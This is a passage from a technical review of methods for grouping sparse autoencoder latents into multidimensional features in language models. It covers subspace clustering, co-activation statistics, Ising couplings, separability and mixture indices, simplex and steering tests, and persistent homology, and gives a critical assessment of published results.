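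### Fitting subspaces instead of comparing pairs

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, drops the requirement that latents of one feature have similar directions. The method is k-subspace clustering, which resembles k-means but replaces each centre with a subspace through zero. As *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* (2017) describes it, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

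1. Assign each vector to the nearest subspace. For decoder vectors of length 1, this is the subspace that contains the largest share of the vector's squared length.
2. Refit each subspace to its assigned vectors by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that account for the most variation.

The quantity to minimise is the total squared length that the subspaces miss:

Σ ||dᵢ − Pdᵢ||², summing over all latents i

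where dᵢ is a decoder vector and Pdᵢ is its projection onto the subspace of its group. The angle between two members of a group doesn't enter into this. Opposite vectors count as lying on the same line, and perpendicular ones can share a plane.

For example, three latents in one plane at 0, 90 and 225 degrees have pairwise cosine similarities of 0, −0.71 and −0.71, so no threshold above zero would link any of them. Suppose a second, perpendicular plane contains three latents arranged in the same way, and the six latents are split into two groups of rank 2, each fitted with a two-dimensional subspace. The correct grouping, with one group per plane, fits every latent exactly. A group with two latents from one plane and one from the other spans three dimensions, so a two-dimensional subspace can't fit it exactly. The correct grouping therefore has the lowest error, even though no two latents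 in a group are similar.

Levinson applied the method to the 16,384 decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. He clustered decoder vectors rather than the model's activations because decoder vectors show which latents write into similar subspaces. He ran the algorithm once with 512 groups, averaging 32 latents each, and once with 768 groups, averaging about 21, and kept the groups with an estimated rank of at least 3. This filter suited a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues, but it would discard a circle centred on zero, which has rank 2, unless the latents also shared a direction outside the plane.

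The starting subspaces came from a pivoted QR decomposition of the decoder matrix. This procedure picks one decoder vector, removes its direction from all the others, picks the vector with the most length left, and repeats. This spreads the chosen vectors widely, and Levinson reports that the algorithm converged much better than from a random start. A possible drawback is that when two latents of the same feature are perpendicular, the procedure may pick both as starting vectors. They would then begin in separate groups, and only the later refitting could bring them together.

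Before turning to Gemma, Levinson tested the pipeline on a small transformer whose training data combined five independent hidden processes. When the latents were divided into six groups, five groups each matched a different process and the sixth was noise. Predictions of each process's state from its group explained 31 to 89 percent of the variance on new data, and 61 percent on average. This test was harder than the one with two circles because the transformer stored several of the processes along shared directions. But these figures come from the best of many settings, and the number of groups was close to the true number of processes, which is not known for Gemma.

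The method's main drawback is that the user must supply these numbers. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012) lists the same drawbacks for a family of related algorithms, which generally require the number and dimensions of the subspaces and give results that depend on the starting point. If the rank is too high, a group of latents that lie in a plane can take in an unrelated latent without increasing the error. If it is too low, the algorithm has to split a feature or represent it badly. *A Unifying Family of Data-Adaptive Partitioning Algorithms* (2024) tested data whose true subspaces were two planes and a line, and clustering with the wrong number and dimensions missed the true grouping. The paper offers variants that adapt these settings during the run.

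The alternation is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, a grouping that neither step can improve but that may not be the best one. *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the algorithm finds the correct grouping with high probability, and in very few rounds, if it starts close enough to that grouping. The proof assumes that the data are drawn at random from the subspaces, which is not true of decoder vectors. The 2017 paper on ensembles instead runs the algorithm from many random starts and combines the results, and reports that the combination is much more informative than the best single run.

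Even with the correct settings and a perfect search, the decoder directions may not determine the grouping. Any two decoder vectors span a plane, so if a plane has only two latents, pairing either one with any other latent fits just as well. Four latents may not be enough either. Suppose that two circles lie in perpendicular planes and each has four latents, one in each direction along each axis, as Michaud and colleagues probably found when they varied the circle's radius. A group with both latents from one axis of the first circle and both from one axis of the second also lies exactly in a plane. This wrong grouping has zero error, just like the right one, so only the inputs on which the latents fire can distinguish them.

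## Grouping latents by when they fire

Running an SAE on a sample of text produces a record of which latents fire on which tokens. A latent should fire mainly on tokens where its feature is present, whatever direction the latent points in.

Latents are hard to group by when they fire because those of one feature fire on the same tokens if the SAE captures the feature, but almost never fire together if the SAE shatters it. The first methods used only joint firing as evidence that latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues later developed a method that also uses mutually exclusive firing.

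### Measures of co-activation

Suppose that latent i fires on nᵢ of N tokens, latent j on nⱼ, and both on nᵢⱼ. Dividing these counts by N gives the rates pᵢ, pⱼ and pᵢⱼ. Five common measures compare two latents at a time:

- Conditional co-activation is the share of latent i's tokens on which latent j fires too: P(j | i) = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ. Swapping the two latents generally changes the value.
- Jaccard similarity starts from the tokens on which at least one of the two fires, and takes the share on which both do: nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ).
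- The phi coefficient measures how far joint firing departs from independence, on a scale from −1 to 1: φ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the same departure as a ratio: log₂(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢpⱼ)).
- Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations. It takes into account how strongly the latents fire. For codes of zeros and ones, it equals phi.

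The table applies the first four to an invented sample of a million tokens.

| Pair of latents, with the number of tokens on which each fires | Both fire | Conditional, given the rarer latent | Jaccard | Phi | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (1,000 and 1,000) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated, one very common (1,000 and 500,000) | 500 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours with overlapping ranges (1,000 and 1,000) | 300 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 8.2 |
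| One weekday and all weekdays (1,000 and 7,000) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 7.2 |
| Two different weekdays (1,000 and 1,000) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | −∞ |

Raw count links the very common latent more strongly to the unrelated rare one than it links the overlapping neighbours to each other. Conditional co-activation has the same problem, but phi and PMI correct for it. None of the measures handles the last row well. Jaccard and phi barely distinguish two weekdays from two unrelated latents, and PMI is minus infinity both for the weekdays and for any unrelated pair that happens not to fire together in the sample.

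### Co-occurrence in blocks of text

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions. They passed 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and recorded when about 16,000 latents in layer 12 fired. Two latents counted as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They turned the co-occurrence counts into a similarity score for every pair and ran spectral clustering, as Engels and colleagues had on decoder vectors, but with only two or three groups.

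With two groups, one contained latents for code and mathematics and the other contained latents for English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues call the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. In the three-way division, a lobe has more than 5,000 latents on average, so lobes are large functional regions of the dictionary rather than single multidimensional features.

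The study tried Jaccard similarity, phi and three other measures. The lobes based on phi matched the decoder geometry best, as measured by their overlap with groups based on cosine similarity and by how accurately a classifier could predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector. These results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from random controls, respectively. That rules out chance, but with thousands of latents even a loose match can be this significant. Matching the decoder geometry is also not the main thing a grouping procedure needs from firing data, because the decoder vectors already supply that geometry.

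Block length strongly affects which latents appear related. Latents for Monday and Thursday do not fire on the same token, but a timetable mentions both days within 256 tokens. With a long block, the weekday latents can therefore count as co-occurring and be grouped together, but so can every other latent that fires on timetables, including those for times and places.

### Groups of latents that fire on the same token

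In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted joint firing on single tokens. Their procedure resembles the plain algorithm for decoder vectors, with Jaccard similarity in place of cosine similarity:

1. Record which latents fire on each token. For GPT-2 small, ignore activations below 1.5.
2. Compute the Jaccard similarity of every pair and link the latents accordingly.
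3. Search for a threshold that leaves no connected component with more than 200 latents, and delete all links below it.
4. Treat each remaining component of two or more latents as a group.
5. Collect tokens on which the group's latents fire, and run PCA on the activations of those latents.

In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, this produced a group of eight weekday latents. Seven each fire on one day, and PCA arranges their activations in a ring in calendar order. The eighth is linked to all the others and fires on day names that have no space before them, whichever day they name. Judged alone, by the texts on which it fires most strongly, it looks like a second latent for Tuesday.

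The seven single-day latents don't fire together, so they have almost no Jaccard similarity to one another. The hub connects them, although it marks a detail of spelling rather than the order of the days. A similar group for the months also has a hub, but the group is missing May. The dictionary has a latent for May, but the procedure left it on its own.

The same weakness appears with number words in Gemma-2-2B. One group in layer 0 responds to the words "two" to "ten" but not to "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that best indicates a number word, and the latent for "one" was the closest to that direction. It was missing from the group because it rarely fires together with the others, although its decoder vector clearly marks it as a number-word latent. Lowering the threshold would therefore not have fixed the problem cleanly.

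The method works better when latents have overlapping ranges. A group in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent responds most to "some of" and another to "all of", and both fire on phrases in between. The first is stronger for "many of" and the second for "almost all of", so their relative strength indicates the amount. A threshold on activations can remove this overlap. In the earlier toy circle with 8 latents, the two nearest latents fired at 0.85 and 0.20, and ignoring the weaker activation would make them look mutually exclusive.

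Clarke and colleagues also compared SAEs for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 49,152 latents. Latents fired together less often in the larger SAEs, and the groups became smaller. Finer latents therefore leave this method fewer co-firings to group by, whereas clustering by decoder vectors needs many latents so that neighbours point in similar directions. The examples come from a manual search that was not exhaustive, and the groups in Gemma were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2.

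A hub with spokes is not specific to multidimensional features either. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes "feature families", in which a latent for a general concept fires with latents for more specific ones, which rarely fire with each other. Such a family may be a hierarchy of separate one-dimensional features. The researchers found these families by dividing co-occurrence counts by firing frequency, deleting weak links, reducing the graph to a tree, and pointing each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.

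### How much data exclusion requires

Could a procedure group the seven weekday latents without a hub, simply because they avoid one another? The following calculation, which comes from none of these papers, suggests that this takes a lot of text. If two latents each fire on a share q of tokens and never together, then pᵢⱼ = 0 and

φ = (0 − q²) / (q(1 − q)) = −q/(1 − q)

For q = 0.001, this is about −0.001. Two independent latents with this firing rate would fire together on one token in a million, on average. In a sample of a million tokens, there is a 37 percent chance that they would never fire together and so would look like a truly exclusive pair.

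A sample three times as large reduces this chance to 5 percent, which is enough for a single pair. But an SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs. Limiting the expected false alarms to about one requires a sample large enough that an independent pair would fire together about 20 times.

| Share of tokens on which each latent fires | Phi for an exclusive pair | Joint firings per million tokens if independent | Tokens for 20 expected joint firings |
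|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0101 | 100 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | −0.0010 | 1 | 20 million |
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.01 | 2 billion |

Attraction is much easier to detect. The overlapping neighbours in the first table fired together 300 times in a million tokens, compared with the one time expected if they fired independently.

Exclusion is also easy to see in the right subset of the data. Among tokens that name a weekday, each day's latent fires on about one in seven, and phi for any two of these latents is −0.17. Selecting those tokens requires already knowing about the feature, unless a latent in the dictionary can be used to select them.

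### Couplings that account for the other latents

Bhalla and colleagues use a model that describes all latents jointly. The Ising model originated in physics as a description of magnets, and neuroscientists later applied it to the firing of groups of neurons. Each latent has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

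where the first sum runs over all pairs and the second over all latents. The field hᵢ makes latent i fire more or less often in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ makes latents i and j favour the same state if it is positive and opposite states if it is negative.

The model implies a simple formula for one latent when the states of all the others are known:

log(odds that latent i fires) = 2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

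When latent j switches from silent to firing and the other latents stay fixed, the log-odds that latent i fires change by 4Jᵢⱼ. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same number. If the coupling is zero, latent j provides no further information about latent i once the states of the other latents are known.

This removes some indirect links. Suppose a latent for sports reports fires on 1 percent of tokens. Two other latents each fire on 10 percent of those tokens and on 0.1 percent of the rest, independently of each other in both cases. Overall, they fire together about 25 times as often as expected by chance, but their coupling is exactly zero because the sports latent explains the whole connection. The correction works only if the dictionary has a latent for the shared topic.

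The same property can reveal when latents exclude each other. Suppose a latent for all weekdays fires on 7,000 tokens in a million, and each day's latent fires on a seventh of them. If the day latents depended only on this general latent, any two would fire together on about 7,000/49 = 143 tokens. In fact they never fire together, so the best-fitting coupling between them is strongly negative. Phi, which ignores the general latent, would need about 20 times as much text to detect the same exclusion reliably. This example is idealized, but the largest GPT-2 dictionary in the calendar study had three latents that fired on every weekday.

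### From couplings to groups

Bhalla and colleagues describe the full procedure for their synthetic SAEs, which have 512 latents:

1. Convert each code to states of +1 and −1, discarding how strongly the latents fire.
2. Fit the fields and couplings by pseudo-likelihood. The exact likelihood requires a sum over all 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible patterns. Pseudo-likelihood replaces it with the probability of each latent's state given all the others, as in the formula for the odds. This amounts to one logistic regression per latent, with the constraint that Jᵢⱼ equals Jⱼᵢ.
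3. Regularize the fit, meaning that large couplings incur a penalty. Choose the strength of the penalty with the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC), which weighs how well the model fits against how many couplings it uses. Its setting γ, here 0.5, adds a further cost when there are many possible couplings to choose from.
4. Take the absolute value of every coupling and run Louvain community detection. This algorithm moves latents between groups as long as the links within groups become stronger than expected by chance. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.
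5. Run PCA on the codes of each group and look for a spectral gap, a sharp drop in variance after the first few components. A gap indicates that the group's activity has few dimensions, as the activity of a manifold should.

The absolute value in step 4 lets the procedure find shattered features, because a strong negative coupling then links two latents just as a strong positive one does. If negative couplings counted as repulsion, Louvain would separate latents that tend not to fire together.

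Once the groups exist, the signs of the couplings help distinguish capture, shattering and dilution. Bhalla and colleagues define the signed cohesion ρ of a group as the average sign of the couplings over all its pairs. In capture, the group is about as large as the feature's dimension, and ρ is close to +1. In shattering, the group is much larger and ρ is close to −1. In dilution, the group is also much larger, but attraction and exclusion largely cancel out.

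Attraction and exclusion nearly cancel in the idealized code for years described earlier. Ten latents for the final digit and ten for the decades of one century form 190 pairs. The two latents exclude each other in the 45 digit pairs and the 45 decade pairs, and attract each other in the 100 mixed pairs. This gives ρ = (100 − 90)/190 = 0.05, which indicates dilution.

A value near zero can also result from too little data. If the sample is too small to reveal an exclusion, regularization makes the coupling zero or so small that its sign is mostly noise. A shattered feature whose latents rarely fire could then have the same ρ as a diluted one. This weakens one of the arguments that trained SAEs are in dilution, although the tuning curves don't depend on the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues also note that diluted features don't form clear communities in |J|, so they consider the check for a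 spectral gap necessary.

### Results on synthetic data

On the benchmark with 48 known manifolds, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, and decoding each group separately recovered the expected shapes. The blocks were clearest when the SAE allowed about 8 to 16 latents to fire per input, weak when it allowed fewer, and fragmented when it allowed more. Restricted R², which measures how well a few latents reconstruct a manifold, peaked when the SAE allowed only about 4.

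The only evidence for these matches is plots, with no score for how many latents ended up in the right group. The benchmark also doesn't test the main reason for using an Ising model. Its inputs combine manifolds chosen uniformly at random, so no two manifolds share a topic that would make their latents fire together.

### A comparison of five measures

Bhalla and colleagues compared the nine Llama-3.1-8B latents for colours, days and temperature using cosine similarity, conditional co-activation, Pearson correlation, PMI and Ising couplings. A successful measure would show high similarity within each feature and low similarity between features.

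Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three features most clearly. Pearson correlation, like cosine similarity, failed to separate them. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a latent's group depends on which other latents it fires with rather than on its direction.

Unequal firing rates may partly explain why Pearson correlation failed. In the first table, whenever the latent for one weekday fires, the latent for all weekdays fires too, so the conditional measure reaches 1, but phi is only 0.38. Unequal rates would typically lower Pearson correlation in the same way.

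The test is too small to rank the measures in general. Nine latents form 36 pairs, only nine of which join latents from the same feature. The researchers chose the latents using labels and judged the result from plots. A real search has to find the same few latents among tens of thousands, including some that fire very often and inflate conditional co-activation. The three features are also largely unrelated, so the test doesn't show whether any measure can separate related features such as days and months. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model with a small fraction of the computation, so the comparison alone gives no reason to prefer the more complex method.

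### Features found in Llama-3.1-8B

The search without labels used a layer 19 SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 64 fire per token on average. It recovered known manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. Bhalla and colleagues had prepared nine labelled manifolds, but they do not list the weekdays or the years among those the search recovered. They report neither an overall success rate nor the share of groups that were meaningless.

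The search also found a group the researchers had not anticipated. Its latents respond to uncertainty in scientific text, and position on the manifold corresponds to the degree of measurement error or imprecision. For temperature, colours and several other known manifolds, the researchers had shown that moving an activation along the manifold changes the model's output predictably. They report no such experiment for scientific uncertainty, and present the procedure as a way to generate hypotheses.

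They also call grouping after training unreliable, because some latents respond to several things at once and blur the firing statistics. Goodfire says it does not expect this kind of grouping to be the most efficient way to find manifolds and is developing new architectures to find them.

### Half a billion couplings

Each pair of latents has its own coupling. The synthetic SAEs have about 131,000 pairs, and the Llama SAE has 537 million. Bhalla and colleagues do not explain how they handled this many pairs, for example whether they first dropped some latents or pairs. A matrix of this size fits in memory, but its entries are hard to estimate. With 64 of 32,768 latents firing per token, the average latent fires on 0.2 percent of tokens. Two independent latents at this rate would fire together about four times in a million tokens, too few to detect exclusion reliably.

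The forum post *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* shows one way to reduce the number of pairs. Its SAE for the larger model Gemma-2-27B has about 131,000 latents, which form more than 8 billion pairs. For each latent, the method keeps only the latents most strongly correlated with it as candidates. It then predicts the latent's activation from those of its candidates using LASSO, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Two latents remain linked only if each helps predict the other. Like an Ising coupling, such a link takes other latents into account, but only the preselected ones.

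The author repeated this on 30 random samples, each paired with a control that had been shuffled to remove any relation between latents. About 205,000 links appeared in at least one sample, but based on the controls, an estimated 96 percent of them were due to chance. For the 57,047 links that appeared at least twice, the estimate was 3.5 percent. Only 302 links appeared in all 30 samples.

Those 302 links connected 227 latents. Some small groups were easy to interpret, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be". Many of the smallest groups seemed to consist of near-duplicates. Link strength was only weakly related to cosine similarity, which agrees with the finding that firing patterns and decoder vectors provide different information.

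Preselecting pairs by correlation is unlikely to help with shattered features. If two latents never fire together and each fires on one token in a thousand, their correlation is about −0.001, so preselection would normally discard the pair before the regression could use it.

### SAEs that fix how many latents fire

A zero coupling means two latents are independent given all the others, but the theorem behind this interpretation requires every pattern of states to have nonzero probability. Two latents that never fire together violate this condition. The best-fitting coupling for such a pair is minus infinity, and only regularization keeps the estimate finite.

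TopK SAEs, which Bhalla and colleagues used for the synthetic tests, violate it more thoroughly. If exactly k of c latents fire on every input, patterns with any other number of active latents are impossible. The state of each latent then follows from the states of the others. It fires if k − 1 of them fire and is silent if k of them fire. A model with the same large negative coupling between all pairs can reproduce this rule and would predict every latent almost perfectly without containing any information about features.

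The signs of the couplings also become ambiguous. Because the sum of the states is fixed, the sum of their pairwise products is fixed too, so adding a constant to every coupling leaves the relative probabilities of all patterns unchanged. The firing data alone can't determine this constant, even though both |J| and ρ depend on it. It is instead determined by the pseudo-likelihood and the regularization.

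TopK adds little exclusion between a typical pair of latents. If a TopK SAE selected its active latents at random, phi would be −1/(c − 1), or −0.002 for 512 latents. With a budget of 8, two latents that fire at the average rate but never together have a phi of −0.016, eight times as large. This may be why the blocks in the synthetic data were still visible.

This problem affects the Llama SAE less because it uses BatchTopK, which limits the total number of activations across a batch of tokens. The number of latents that fire can differ from one token to the next, so the states of the other latents no longer determine whether the last one fires.

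## Testing whether a group is one feature

Clustering returns groups whether or not the network has any multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,500 groups by eye and found only a handful that were clearly irreducible features they could interpret. A test has to distinguish an irreducible feature from unrelated latents that were grouped together, and from one-dimensional features that are merely mutually exclusive.

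### Reading out a group

The tests mostly use a group's readout, the part of each activation vector that the group accounts for. As in their test with two perpendicular circles, Engels and colleagues drop the vectors on which no latent in the group fires, set all latents outside the group to zero, and decode the remaining latents. They then run PCA on the decoded points and plot the leading components in pairs.

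The circles usually appear in principal components 2 and 3. The first component, which captures the most variance, is typically "intensity", meaning how strongly the group fires as a whole.

A simple model, which is not in the paper, shows when intensity is the first principal component. Suppose each point is s·(a, cos θ, sin θ), where s is the intensity, θ is the position on the circle, and a is the size of the part that all days share. The variance is a²·Var(s) along the shared direction and E[s²]/2 along each direction of the circle. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, these variances are a²/12 and 1/6, so intensity comes first only if a is above 1.41. If a is smaller, the circle would appear in components 1 and 2.

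In three dimensions, these points form a cone with its tip at zero. The cone looks like a disc when viewed along its axis, with the tokens that activate the group most strongly at the rim.

The readout also depends on the encoder. If only one latent in the group fires on each token, every reconstructed point lies on the ray along that latent's decoder vector. The plot then shows the directions of the decoder vectors but no positions between them. Bhalla and colleagues compared several readouts for days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B, using three latents for each. The most faithful readout projected the original activation vectors onto the span of the group's decoder vectors, without using the latents' activations.

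Their prompts varied little except in the quantity of interest, which favours projection. In ordinary text, a projection would also pick up any other feature that overlaps with the subspace. Setting the other latents to zero removes much of this interference.

A two-dimensional plot can also make a shape look more regular than it is. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) note that the weekday and month circles look considerably distorted in three dimensions. When the correct order is known, a rank correlation is less subjective than a plot. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, they found a Spearman correlation above 0.99 between the years' true order and their order along the curve. This check requires labels, so it can't be used to screen thousands of unknown groups.

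### The separability and mixture indices

Engels and colleagues designed two scores that need no labels, one for each way a feature can be reducible. A feature is reducible if it splits into independent parts or into parts that are not active together.

The **separability index** is the smallest mutual information between two parts a and b of the feature, over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. A low index therefore means that some rotation splits the feature into nearly independent parts. For a two-dimensional cloud, the procedure is:

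1. Centre the points and scale them so that their root-mean-square distance from the centre is √2.
2. Clip the cloud to a 6-by-6 square and divide the square into a 40×40 grid.
3. Count the share of points in each cell, p(a, b), and in each row and column, p(a) and p(b).
4. Compute I = Σ p(a, b)·log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))].
5. Repeat this for 1,000 rotation angles and keep the smallest value.

The **mixture index** is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band:

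M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

In two dimensions, the direction v and the offset c define a line, and the band extends to either side of it. With ε = 0.1, the band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A high index means many points lie close to a single line, as they would if one part of the feature were often inactive. Engels and colleagues search for the best band by gradient descent over 10,000 steps, starting with soft edges and gradually sharpening them. If the search misses the best band, the estimated index is too low.

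The table gives values calculated for ideal clouds with unlimited data. The figures are not from the paper.

| Two-dimensional cloud | Separability index, in bits | Mixture index, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled circle | about 2.5 | 22% |
| Seven equally common points around a circle | about 2.0 | 29% |
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 8% |
| One-hot set: two equally common features on separate axes, never active together | 1 or less | at least 50% |

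An irreducible feature should have both a high separability index and a low mixture index, since neither is enough alone. The Gaussian cloud has the lowest mixture index in the table, but it splits into two independent coordinates. The one-hot set has a fairly high separability index because one feature's presence rules out the other, and only the mixture index shows that the set consists of two simpler features.

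The scores have no natural cut-off. In synthetic tests, Engels and colleagues judged a cloud with a mixture index of 18 percent unlikely to be a mixture and one with 26 percent likely to be one. The ideal circle scores between the two, and the seven-point week scores above both. The separability index depends on how fine the grid is, because the mutual information of a perfect circle grows without limit as the cells get finer.

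The score also depends on the number of points, because random gaps in a sparsely filled grid look like dependence between the coordinates. For independent coordinates spread evenly over the grid, these gaps add about 0.1 bits to the score with 10,000 points, and more with fewer. Groups that rarely fire can therefore look less separable than they are.

Applying the definitions to a group with many dimensions would require searching over all rotations of the whole space. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues instead used a computationally feasible approximation, computing both indices in up to four planes (components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5) and averaging them. For a cone, only the 2–3 plane contains the whole circle, so averaging in the other planes weakens the cone's score.

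Averaging can also hide structure that involves more than two dimensions. For example, four equally common points at the corners of a regular tetrahedron form the corners of a square when projected onto a suitable plane. The square's two coordinates are independent, so the separability index in that plane is zero, even though the points can't be split into independent parts in three dimensions. The mixture index is also too low, because a line through two of the square's corners contains half of the points, while a plane through three of the tetrahedron's corners contains three quarters.

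Engels and colleagues ranked the groups by S·(1 − M), and the weekday, month and year groups came in the top 3 percent. They could not interpret some high-scoring groups, so the ranking is better for choosing groups to inspect than for confirming features.

### Testing for mixtures in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson tested for a different shape, a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Any point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A network could use such a point to store the probabilities of being in each of three mutually exclusive situations.

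The groups came from k-subspace clustering of decoder vectors. The readout was essentially the same as above. For each group, Levinson fitted an AANet, a small neural network that finds the corners of a simplex and expresses every point as a mixture of them. He tried two to seven corners and looked for an elbow, the number beyond which more corners barely improved the reconstruction. Thirteen groups passed the screening, eleven with three corners and two with four.

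For comparison, he divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes. Only three of these random groups passed the screening. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, a result at least this favourable to the real groups would occur about 1 percent of the time. The clustering therefore probably found some structure, but the comparison doesn't show what kind.

A triangle can arise without any mixture. Suppose that three latents each fire at a roughly constant strength and never together. The readout then consists of three clusters of points, and any three points form a triangle. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. In such a case, he argues, the best single latent should predict the network's behaviour as well as the position in the triangle does. His main test compares the two:

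1. Select tokens of text whose readout lies near a corner, up to 200 per corner.
2. Find the 50 possible next tokens whose predicted log-probability varies most across this sample.
3. For each of the 50, fit a linear model that predicts the log-probability from the mixture coordinates, and measure R² on held-out data.
4. Do the same with each latent in the group separately, and keep the best R².
5. Compare the 50 pairs of R² values with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one side is consistently higher.

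He then repeated the test on points in the interior of the simplex, where mixture coordinates should matter most. In the table, a win is a next token that the mixture coordinates predicted better than the best single latent did. The steering scores come from a separate test.

| Group | Latents | Wins near the corners, out of 50 | Wins in the interior, out of 50 | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
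| 512_181 | 26 | 50 | 50 | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 50 | 29 | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0 | 50 | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0 | 42 | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 49 | 8 | 0.419 |
| Other eight real groups | 4–26 | 0–10 | 0–8 | 0.118–0.356 (seven tested) |
| Three null groups | 17, 47 and 51 | 0–11 | 0 | 0.150–0.358 |

The mixture coordinates had a significant advantage over the best latent on at least one kind of sample in five of the thirteen real groups, and on both kinds in two of those five. They had no significant advantage in any null group. The margins were moderate. In group 512_181, for example, the average R² near the corners was 0.61 for the mixture coordinates and 0.54 for the best latent. In group 512_229, the values were 0.38 and 0.24.

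Levinson considers it his central result that five real groups passed the test and no null groups did, but there were only three null groups. If the five successes had fallen at random among the sixteen groups, all five would have been real groups 29 percent of the time. Two of the null groups are also much larger than any real group. The p-values for individual groups, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are hard to take literally because the test treats the 50 next tokens as independent. Their log-probabilities all come from the same sample of text, and many probably rise and fall together.

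A significant advantage for the mixture coordinates over single latents is evidence against one latent carrying all the predictive information, but it doesn't show that the group is one feature. A triangle has two free coordinates, so the test compares a model with two inputs to models with one. If a group combined two unrelated features that both affected the next token, the mixture coordinates could easily predict it better than either latent alone. Comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be a stricter test.

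Group 512_181, which has the strongest predictive result, might not be a single feature. Only seven of its 26 latents contribute at least 1 percent of the group's activity near any corner. Their automatic labels range from privilege and inequality to data structures in code. Levinson himself suggests that the group may combine several overlapping distinctions.

### Steering along a group's corners

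Predicting the network's output from a group shows only a correlation, so Levinson also steered the network by changing its activations. First, a language model described the texts near each corner, in 20 independent rounds, and a second model matched new texts to these descriptions. A real group qualified for steering if the matching worked well enough for at least two corners. Five groups did not qualify, including four of the five with a predictive advantage.

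For the other eight groups and the null groups, he added a vector pointing from one corner to another and let Gemma continue the text. He tried three strengths and three durations, with the durations ranging from a single token position to the whole continuation. The steering score is the share of continuations that the second model labeled as matching the target corner, averaged over pairs of corners. The table shows the best of the nine combinations for each group, which inflates all the scores.

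The null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, and only one real group scored above that range. Steering with randomly grouped latents can evidently shift a network's output in a describable way, so a steering score means little without a comparison to null groups.

The exception is group 768_596, at 0.419, the only group with positive evidence from both tests. If the eleven groups did not differ, one of the eight real ones would still have the top score 73 percent of the time. Levinson labels the group's three corners third-person, first-person and second-person language. He calls the second-person corner a phantom because the second model could hardly recognise texts from it, even though 78 percent of the near-corner examples lie there. The evidence for steering comes from the other two corners, with scores of 0.667 and 0.429 for the two directions between them.

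Only one edge of this triangle is therefore well supported, and an edge takes only one dimension. Near each corner, one latent also accounts for at least 97 percent of the group's activity. The automatic labels of these three latents describe code, charitable donations and conversational phrases, which don't obviously correspond to grammatical person. So even the best candidate in the study is weak evidence for a multidimensional feature.

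Levinson also checked whether the network's predictions for the next token differed more between corners than within them. They did for all thirteen real groups and all three null groups, so this check can't distinguish real groups from null ones. He presents the results as preliminary and notes that natural text has no verified labels for the hidden states that a simplex might represent.

### Looking for loops with persistent homology

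Persistent homology, a method from topology that detects holes in a cloud of points, can test for circles without relying on two-dimensional plots. It links all pairs of points closer than some distance, fills in every triangle whose sides are all linked, and repeats this as the distance grows. A loop appears when the links close a ring and disappears when triangles fill the ring. Loops that last over a wide range of distances probably reflect the shape of the data, while short-lived ones are usually noise.

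In the ideal week, the seven days are points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A loop appears at a distance of 0.87, when neighbouring days become linked, and lasts until 1.95, when all pairs are linked.

Siddharth Setlur applied this method to SAE groups in the blog post *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*. He clustered decoder vectors as Engels and colleagues had, reduced each group's readout to its first 20 principal components, and computed two "ring scores" that measure how prominent the main loop is. One accounts for the size of the cloud, and the other uses the ratio of the distance at which a loop disappears to the distance at which it appears.

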